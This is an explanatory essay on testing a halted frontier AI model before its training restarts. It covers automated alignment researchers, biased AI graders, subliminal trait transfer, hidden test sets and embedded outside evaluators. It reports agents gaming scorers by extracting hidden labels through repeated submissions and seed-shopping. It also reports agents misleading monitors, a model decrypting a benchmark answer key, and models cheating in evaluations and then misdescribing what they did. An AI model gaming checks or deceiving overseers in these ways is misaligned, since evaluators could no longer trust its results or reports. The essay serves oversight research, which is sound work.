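OpenAI's dissent report separates the people who write a safety case from the person who challenges it. When an AI model does the research, the developer also has to keep that model away from the scoring. Anthropic tried this in a study it announced in April 2026. Copies of its model Claude worked on an open problem in alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The copies chose their own ideas and ran the experiments, while human researchers kept the correct answers out of their reach. The study is one of the more detailed records of what AI models do as researchers when someone else controls the scoring, though Claude had not been halted and the study was not about restarting training.

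### The task and its score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked the agents to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times larger. Both are small, openly available models. In the main task, a model picks the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the student learns from those labels.

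The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. The weak baseline is the teacher's own accuracy, and the ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches after training on correct labels.

PGR = (result − weak baseline) ÷ (ceiling − weak baseline)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels scores

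(75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's performance.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

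The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 probably overstates the agents' advantage over the two researchers. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts and see the score each time, so they could pick methods that happened to suit that test set.

The transfer tests are better evidence, because the agents had not developed their methods on those tasks. The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding results worse.

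The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. The model's score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the signal they drew from the model was too weak, and they tried only one way of drawing it. Anthropic describes the method they tested as the agents' most effective, but the paper identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried in production training.

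### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. An agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which compared them with the labels and returned a PGR score without using an AI judge.

The agents still raised the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In the coding task, the student had to predict whether a program was correct, and agents simply ran the programs to find out. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which of those models tended to be right. Some agents repeated a training run with many random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set its starting conditions, and kept the luckiest result.

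Agents also extracted correct labels from the server. They changed a single prediction, submitted again and learned the correct label from whether the score rose or fell. They did this for the five test questions they were least sure of. With the figures above and a test of 1,000 questions, each additional correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.005, so five labels would add at most 0.025 to PGR. An agent that did this for every question would learn every label. Using them all would give 100% accuracy and an implausible PGR of 2, but using only enough to reach 75% accuracy would give the same PGR of 0.75 as an honest method.

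If the agents had held the labels and reported their own scores, nobody could have told a good training method from copied labels. But taking the scoring away from them was not enough, because the server still gave the maths shortcut full credit for its correct answers. Taken at face value, that score meant a weak model could supervise a strong one at maths, even though the weak model had played no part. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, and concluded that people have to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

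The study kept the scoring separate from the model, but the result was not independent of Anthropic, which made Claude, supported the research and announced the outcome. The agents were also working on another company's models, not investigating their own behaviour.

### Agents that repair misbehaving models

A study from August 2026 more closely resembles the work that follows a halt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and power seeking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. A separate evaluator loaded each trained model and scored it. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to a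 further benchmark that their instructions did not mention. On all ten problems, the model trained with the top-ranked method scored better than the untrained model on that hidden benchmark.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

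The checks for cheating were less independent than the scoring because Opus 4.8 was reviewing the work of other copies of itself. Before each training run, one Opus 4.8 monitor checked the agent's code against the rules, and another monitor compared the code with a description that the agent had to finalise before seeing any results. Afterwards, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that Opus 4.8 recognised, and if it missed half, the true rate was about 4.9%.

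In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The researchers rejected any attempt that made the model more aware of being tested. But Sonnet 5 had spent its time improving the model's score on that same audit, so the 65% is weak evidence about any failure the audit does not cover.

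### Models that grade their own work or a relative's

A developer might use another copy of the halted model, or a closely related model, as the grader. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on how well they judge their own actions. The models rated the same action in two settings. In one, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the other, the model rated the action straight after taking it, or after a transcript that made it look as if it had.

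The models rated actions more leniently when the actions appeared to be their own. When they rated code fixes in a new conversation, a randomly chosen good fix got a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when a model rated a fix in the same reply where it wrote it. In another setting, models became five times as likely to approve code written after hidden instructions had led them to add a security flaw. Explicitly telling a model that the work was its own made little difference, and more reasoning did not reliably help.

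The bias was strongest when the model had produced the work itself, and often weak or absent when the work came from elsewhere. A developer that tests its monitor on other models' actions may therefore overrate the monitor. Starting a new conversation for each rating is a simple remedy.

Starting a new conversation would not remove any preference a model has for writing by other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four judges, each from a different family of open models, compare pairs of answers in both orders, collecting 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers. Because some families write better answers than others, the researchers compared how each family's answers did with the judge from that family and with the other three judges. All four families' answers did better with their own family's judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

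Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not shrink the judges' preference for related models' answers. Familiarity accounted for much of the preference, at least statistically. Related models' text was about twice as predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this cut the estimated preference by 61%.

This preference varies by model. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. A developer would therefore have to measure the bias of the grader it planned to use.

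These two studies used older models and mostly tested judgments of which answer was better, not whether an action was dangerous. An increase of about seven points would rarely turn a clear failure on a safety test into a pass, though it could decide a close case. Neither measured whether related models miss the same problems, which matters more for deciding whether to restart training.

### Training on a halted model's data

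OpenAI's restart left out the model that had caused the September halt. Replacing a model this way helps less if the new one learns the same tendency from data the old one produced.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that this can happen even when the data look harmless, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) describes the original experiment. Cloud's team instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls, then trained a student model on the numbers. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction. After training, it tended to choose owls when asked about its favourite animal.

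*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Students of a teacher told to hate cats named one in 39%, so the topic transferred much better than the attitude.

Bad behaviour can spread between models in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give harmful answers. They then used these versions as teachers for student models that started from the well-behaved original. The original gave harmful but coherent answers to 6.7% of test prompts, and the teachers did so for 83.3%. The students learned from either ordinary requests or maths problems, using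 one of three methods.

| How the student learned | Harmful answers after ordinary requests | Harmful answers after maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Writing its own answers, which the teacher scored piece by piece | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next piece of text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

When the student learned from the teacher's answers to ordinary requests, the transfer occurred even though another AI model had first removed any answers that looked harmful. The second row matters for grading because the teacher wrote nothing. This suggests that a halted model could pass on its behaviour even if it only scored a new model's training. However, the method scores every small piece of text, which gives the student far more information than the single pass or fail that an RL run might use. Well-behaved teachers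 could also undo the damage by the same three routes.

It is unclear how far this applies to frontier training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In their default setup, a student model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when training and testing used the same instructions, but the same student reached only 12.9% when the test left them out. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with this kind of add-on, and Askin and colleagues used LoRA too. However, Nief and colleagues note that the 2025 experiments found strong and consistent effects through OpenAI's commercial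 training service, whose methods are not public.

The transfer mainly occurs when teacher and student start from the same model. Blank and colleagues explain that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. The numbers don't have that effect on a different model because it represents owls differently. A developer that restarts from an earlier version of the halted model and trains it on the halted model's data therefore creates the conditions in which the transfer works best.

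Testing the new model for the old fault may not be enough. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how training changed a student's preference for each of 30 related traits. In 678 of 900 cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

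Some early methods look for a hidden trait directly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes one that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from the data, even when the student has not picked up the trait. Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait of nearly every student from the changes in its weights. Both studies looked for simple preferences, and a habit of hiding mistakes might be much harder to find.

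### Claims that are easy to score

Keeping the halted model out of all this work could deprive the developer of its most capable researcher. Anthropic argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. A halt adds to the time pressure. People can sometimes check the model's results without trusting it. Wen and colleagues, for example, spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them.

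Sonnet 5 did useful repair work on a model somewhat more capable than itself, which weakens the argument from skill. A developer could often give the job to an older model that has not been halted. The older model would not be the one under suspicion, though it might share some of the halted model's faults if both come from the same family.

The argument from checking is strong when a claim is easy to score. Suppose the halted model proposes a change to training and predicts that escapes from a test environment will fall from 5% of runs to 1%. People can read the proposal, another team can train the model, and engineers can count escapes in the network logs. The halted model's motives don't affect the result, as with the flaws that OpenAI's red-teaming models found. In such cases there is little reason to refuse its help, provided it can't access the scoring and somebody inspects the method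 for shortcuts.

Training data written by the halted model needs more care, because inspection might not reveal a hidden trait. In the Sonnet 5 trial, the agent's only job was to create training data for a related model. Its best solution used about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets, which probably leaves less room for hidden signals than free-form text would.

### Claims that are hard to score

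A decision to restart also depends on claims that no server can score, such as whether a fall in test escapes means the model is safer in general. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that AI systems doing research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments on such questions, even without trying to deceive anyone.

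They argue that because developers train models partly on human approval, the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so a safety assessment that combines many of their results is more likely to contain shared errors. Researchers can't safely rely on trial and error to find these mistakes, because they might discover one only after deploying a dangerous model.

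Human scientists also share assumptions and miss mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only that the problem is likely to be worse with AI. They have no experiment comparing the hidden errors in human and AI safety assessments, so the size of the difference is unknown. They cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. They also set aside the possibility that the AI researcher is deliberately sabotaging the work, which a developer can't safely do for a model it has halted over its behaviour.

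The root-cause experiments in OpenAI's guidelines can make part of a hard-to-check claim easier to check. If the halted model's output attributes its escapes to a faulty training task, a large fall in escapes when the run is repeated without that task would support the explanation, whatever its source. But if the halted model was also used to choose which explanations to test, the more worrying ones may not have been tested. People, or at least an unrelated model, would have to list the rival explanations and decide whether the repeated run was close enough to the original to settle the question.

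## Keeping tests hidden from the model

Even a well-chosen repeat of a training run ends with a test of the new model. A good result is weak evidence if the model or the people training it have already seen the questions, so developers keep some tests back. A company may call a test "held out" because it has never seen the test, or because it has seen it and promised not to train on it.

### Who owned and saw FrontierMath

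FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI's o3 model set a record on it soon afterwards. A dispute followed in January 2025 because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch was still finalising a held-out set of 50, for which OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

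| | Main set | Held-out set of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who had the problem statements | Epoch and OpenAI | Epoch and OpenAI |
| Who had the solutions | Epoch and OpenAI | Epoch |
| Who could score a model against the solutions | Epoch and OpenAI | Epoch |

For the main set, Epoch relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, according to an Epoch statement reproduced in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch also noted that OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out", and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the agreement. But a developer can keep such a promise and still benefit from having the test, for instance by choosing the version of a model that does best on it.

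A developer can also be wrong about what it trained on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test puzzles. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test with the ARC Foundation's scores on a semi-private set, which Anthropic had not trained on. Without the semi-private set, nobody could have said how much of the model's performance came from training on the test puzzles.

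Epoch had no set of held-out problems ready when OpenAI announced o3's record score. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A developer that starts writing hidden tests after a halt will have the same problem, and its executives will be waiting to restart while it writes them.

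Fifty problems also give a fairly imprecise check. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% on a set of that size. If it had memorised some of the other 250, it would have to score about 13 points higher on those than on the held-out fifty before luck became an unlikely explanation.

Withholding only the solutions gives some protection in mathematics, where finding them is the hard part, but would give almost none in a safety test. Everyone knows that an agent should not break out of its test environment, so testers need to hide the scenario that gives it the chance to do so.

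### Claude and the BrowseComp answers

Epoch's arrangement guarded against the developer, but in early 2026 a model obtained, by itself, the answers to BrowseComp, a test of how well AI agents find obscure facts on the web. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that the Anthropic model detected that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark, and obtained the answer key.

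Anthropic improved its method for detecting unintended solutions and corrected the scores of two models. For the multi-agent results, it blocked the leaks and reran the affected questions. For the single-agent results, it only marked the newly detected solutions as wrong.

| Model and set-up | Unintended solutions newly flagged | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
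| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

The 11 questions counted for Opus 4.6 include every kind of unintended solution, and the model recognised the test in only some of them. Anthropic found that once the leaks were gone, Opus 4.6 still got 8 of its 11 right and Sonnet 4.6 got 5 of its 11 right. Losing three questions changed the Opus score by 0.24 points, which implies a benchmark of about 1,250 questions, so 11 is just under 1% of the total.

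The score remained almost as good a measure of skill at searching the web. For a restart, however, the developer wants to know whether a model will go around a barrier at all, so a single success at obtaining an answer key matters even if it adds nothing to the score. The corrections also show that the count depends heavily on the detection method. Anthropic's original method had missed all 12 of the single-agent cases, and the company rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up for each model.

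### Cheating while the test is running

In July 2026, agents taking a test broke into Hugging Face, which led OpenAI to pause some of its training. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Keeping the answers secret would not have removed that motive, so the scoring method and the machines that run it need the same protection.

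The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for this sort of behaviour across many models. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to hack within set limits to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside those limits or breaking an explicit rule to take a shortcut. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat, but every model it analysed sometimes tried to. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the evaluation software in case it leaked the answer.

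Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its capability. If so, retraining after a halt could raise or lower the rate, and a developer would have to measure it again each time.

Having someone other than the developer run a test doesn't by itself prevent the model from gaining access to it. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to pass and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

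AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. They often presented the action as allowed, though they may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more helpful, because it often did not address the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. A halted model's own account of how it passed a test is therefore poor evidence.

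AISI found the attempts with an AI monitor, which it had checked against examples of cheating that people had identified. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums. People also review the transcripts behind its published capability results, and AISI knows of no successful cheating in those results. This is reassuring only about cheating that people can spot, which AISI expects to become harder to do as models improve. It also warns that faster releases will leave outside testers less time to look.

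Cheating can ruin a measurement even when it is detected. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is roughly the length of the tasks the model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts. METR did not consider any of these values reliable. If a developer had promised to restart training only below a certain time horizon, its choice of how to count cheating attempts could have decided whether it met that condition.

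### Recognising a test without having seen it

A secret test scenario can still look staged. Even one written yesterday may contain an invented company, a conveniently unguarded password and a task that no real customer would want done. A model that has read many published safety tests during training can recognise this kind of scenario as a test.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity, which is how well test results carry over to real use. It covers both under "static evals", the fixed tests that OpenAI uses for known risks. OpenAI also monitors models during training and deployment, simulates deployment, and does adversarial auditing, which means searching for ways to make a model misbehave.

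An advantage of monitoring real use is that the model has no test to recognise. But a retrained model may not be in use yet. If so, the developer has only tests and simulations, at least until it restarts something.

The problem of models recognizing tests has grown quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests, and it studied situationally aware reasoning that had increased during RL training. By June, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the level of American models within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional.

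Comparisons over time are unreliable because a model that does better on the same secret test after another month of RL may only have become quicker to recognise when it is being tested.

#### How much awareness changes behaviour

Researchers have tried to measure the effect of test awareness by altering it. In experiments that The Decoder described in 2025, removing thoughts about being in a test from a model's written reasoning led to more covert actions, and adding such thoughts led to fewer. The models had been trained against scheming, and that training had made them mention tests more explicitly. Some of the apparent improvement from the training may have come from models behaving better because they thought they were being tested.

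Anthropic instead suppressed one of the model's internal signals associated with being in a test, according to its system card for Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The model talked less about tests and misbehaved moderately more, at a rate above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing other signals, or random ones as a control, had much smaller effects. This is useful evidence that the ordinary audit had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was. But outside testers can use the method only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals, and it works only on signals that somebody has found.

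Agents can also behave worse in safety evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models they studied did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use at OpenAI, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the evaluation's purpose. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

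A model that mistakes a test of restraint for a test of persistence might bypass a restriction because it expects credit for finishing. It would then fail the test even though it would have respected the same restriction in a real task. So a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every safety score is too good. The developer needs to know what the model thought the test was for, and preferably how it behaves in similar real work, which few outside testers can observe.

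In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum writer peralice (2026) reports a small experiment from the same month that put two Claude models in a honeypot where they could cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Because the sentence mentions behaviour, it reveals part of the test's objective as well as the fact that there is a test. The results would therefore fit the OpenAI finding, despite their apparent conflict with Hsu and Arnesen. However, the two studies used different models, and peralice called these results from a couple of days' work very tentative.

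Fable 5.2 looked remarkably honest on peralice's wider set of honeypots, cheating in about 10% of runs, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, and peralice's impression was that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, much of the difference between their honeypot results came from how often each model recognised a honeypot. Astra's clean honeypot record may also reflect how often it recognised the tests.

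Anthropic reports how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its actions, but not how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), draws on the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge scored the link between test awareness and the model's actions from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was 6 or more, which means the awareness shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe. Without that information, readers can only become less confident in the audit and can't adjust its result.

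### How many clean trials a restart needs

Suppose a model goes through *n* hidden trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

This is the rule behind the 300 clean replays that OpenAI would have needed for a limit of 1%. To get below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 if there is one failure. Even 1 in 1,000 isn't a demanding standard for a model in heavy use, since a model given 100,000 tasks a day could still fail 100 of them.

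The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the scorer notices every failure, and that the model behaves as it would outside the test. Each assumption can fail in ways that the earlier cases make easy to imagine:

- A developer might write 300 scenarios and make ten versions of each by changing names and file contents. If the model always responds the same way to all ten, the 3,000 trials carry only as much information as 300, and the bound is 1%.
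- If the monitor catches only half of the failures, a clean record in 3,000 trials gives a bound of 2 in 1,000.
- Suppose awareness of the test prevents all misbehaviour in 43% of trials, to borrow Anthropic's figure for a different purpose. Only 1,710 trials remain informative, and the bound rises to about 1 in 570.

The last calculation is optimistic if the most tempting scenarios are also the easiest for the model to recognise as tests. Those are the trials in which it would otherwise have misbehaved, so recognising them removes more evidence than recognising the same number of other trials. In the worst case, the model recognises every scenario that could have exposed it, and 3,000 clean trials provide no more evidence than 30.

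### Luck from repeated testing

A hidden test also loses value each time a developer uses it to choose between models. Suppose the test has 400 questions and a model's true accuracy is 90%. Chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

Suppose the developer has 20 versions of the model, all exactly this good, and keeps the one with the highest score. The best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version will score about 1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points too high.

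| Equally good versions tested | Expected score of the best one | Points due to luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 91.7% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 92.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 | 93.8% | 3.8 |

Nobody has leaked a question or trained on one. On a new set of questions, we would expect the winner to fall back to 90%. Versions from the same training run tend to get the same questions right, which makes the effect smaller. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best score of 20 would be about 2 points too high.

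A difference of two or three percentage points matters most near a pass mark. If the pass mark is 92%, a version with a true accuracy of 90% has about a 10% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 20 such independent versions passes is nearly 90%. A developer that keeps adjusting and retesting a halted model can therefore get a pass without improving the model. The remedy is to choose the version using one set of questions and then test it once on another.

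### Rules for a hidden test

People who did not train the model, preferably from outside the company, should write the test without help from the halted model or related models. They should write it before retraining begins if possible, and keep adding scenarios, because OpenAI concluded from its work with a long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Real incidents are good material because they look less staged, but published ones may be in the next model's training data.

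The questions, answers and scoring code should be on systems that neither the training team nor the model's agents can reach. Whoever keeps them should record every access. FrontierMath shows why ownership matters, because the developer that paid for the problems also decided who else could see them. A contract can separate payment from access by having the developer pay a fixed fee for a test that somebody else owns.

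Running a test can expose it, even if it is stored securely. Outside testers usually reach a frontier model through its developer's servers, so each trial sends the scenario to the company under review. The scenario is then no longer secret after its first use, unless the developer agrees to discard or seal the records and someone can check that it has. Testers could instead run the model on isolated machines they control, but then the developer has to trust them with the model's weights.

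Feedback is the hardest thing to get right. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment worked out hidden labels from changes in their score. Reporting only a pass or fail reveals much less, and limiting the number of attempts reduces the leak further. But a developer that learns only that its model failed can't tell what to repair. One workable compromise is to give the developer transcripts of some failures and never reuse those scenarios.

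The parties should agree in advance on the events that automatically trigger a scenario's retirement. A scenario should be retired once the developer has seen it, a transcript of it has entered training data, or models start to identify it as a test. The whole set should be retired after an agreed number of uses. The testers can then publish the retired scenarios so that critics can judge whether the test was fair without spoiling the current one.

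Maintaining a supply of hidden tests is therefore expensive. Suppose a specialist needs a full day to write and check one realistic scenario, at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues gave as a researcher's cost. A set of 400 would cost $480,000. The 3,000 scenarios needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 would cost $3.6 million and take one person nearly 14 years, so a large team would have to start long before the halt. If the first attempt to restart fails and the developer learns enough about the test to spoil it, the next attempt will require another 3,000 scenarios.

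Writing 300 scenarios and varying each one ten times would cut the cost to about $360,000 plus the cost of the variations, but in the worst case the bound would go back up to 1%. AI agents could write all 3,000 scenarios for $96,000 if they took the same number of hours at $4 an hour. The developer would then have to show that the agents did not share the halted model's blind spots, and that the halted model could not recognise their scenarios more easily than human-written ones. A large training run costs a frontier developer far more than $3.6 million, so the developer is more likely to be short of time and of people who can write scenarios that a model mistakes for real work than of money.

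## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders who want to run their own hidden tests need access to the model, and the company under review normally controls that access. Between September and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let some outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work on their premises. These evaluators are meant to have roughly the same access as employees, including to models partway through training, monitoring records and the staff who know what went wrong. If training stopped again, they might be the first outsiders able to examine the case for restarting it. Their contracts affect whether they could do this in time and whom they could tell.

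### From finished models to models in training

The new arrangements are more generous than those of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers, which required them to get the company's written approval for any publication. OpenAI treated its unreleased models, their outputs, the testers' own work product and the contract terms as confidential. A tester who thought the terms had weakened a study could not freely tell readers what the terms were. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers published reports.

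OpenAI gave some of these testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' written reasoning. Where necessary, it also offered zero data retention, so it kept no record of the tests, which would help keep hidden tests secret.

Some experiments needed more computing or expertise than outsiders had, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods instead. For example, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. The reviewers found gaps in the method, and OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Outsiders could review a restart case this way quickly, but they would still be relying on the company's own results.

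Much outside testing also came late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks depend on a company's monitors and procedures, which testers can't judge from the model alone. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit if companies bought more of it, but the July incident supports its argument.

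Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, which was to give a team "ongoing, employee-like access" so that it could verify safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both the training process and finished models. On 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI called such access "a great idea", and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes his statement as a vow to provide it.

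### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

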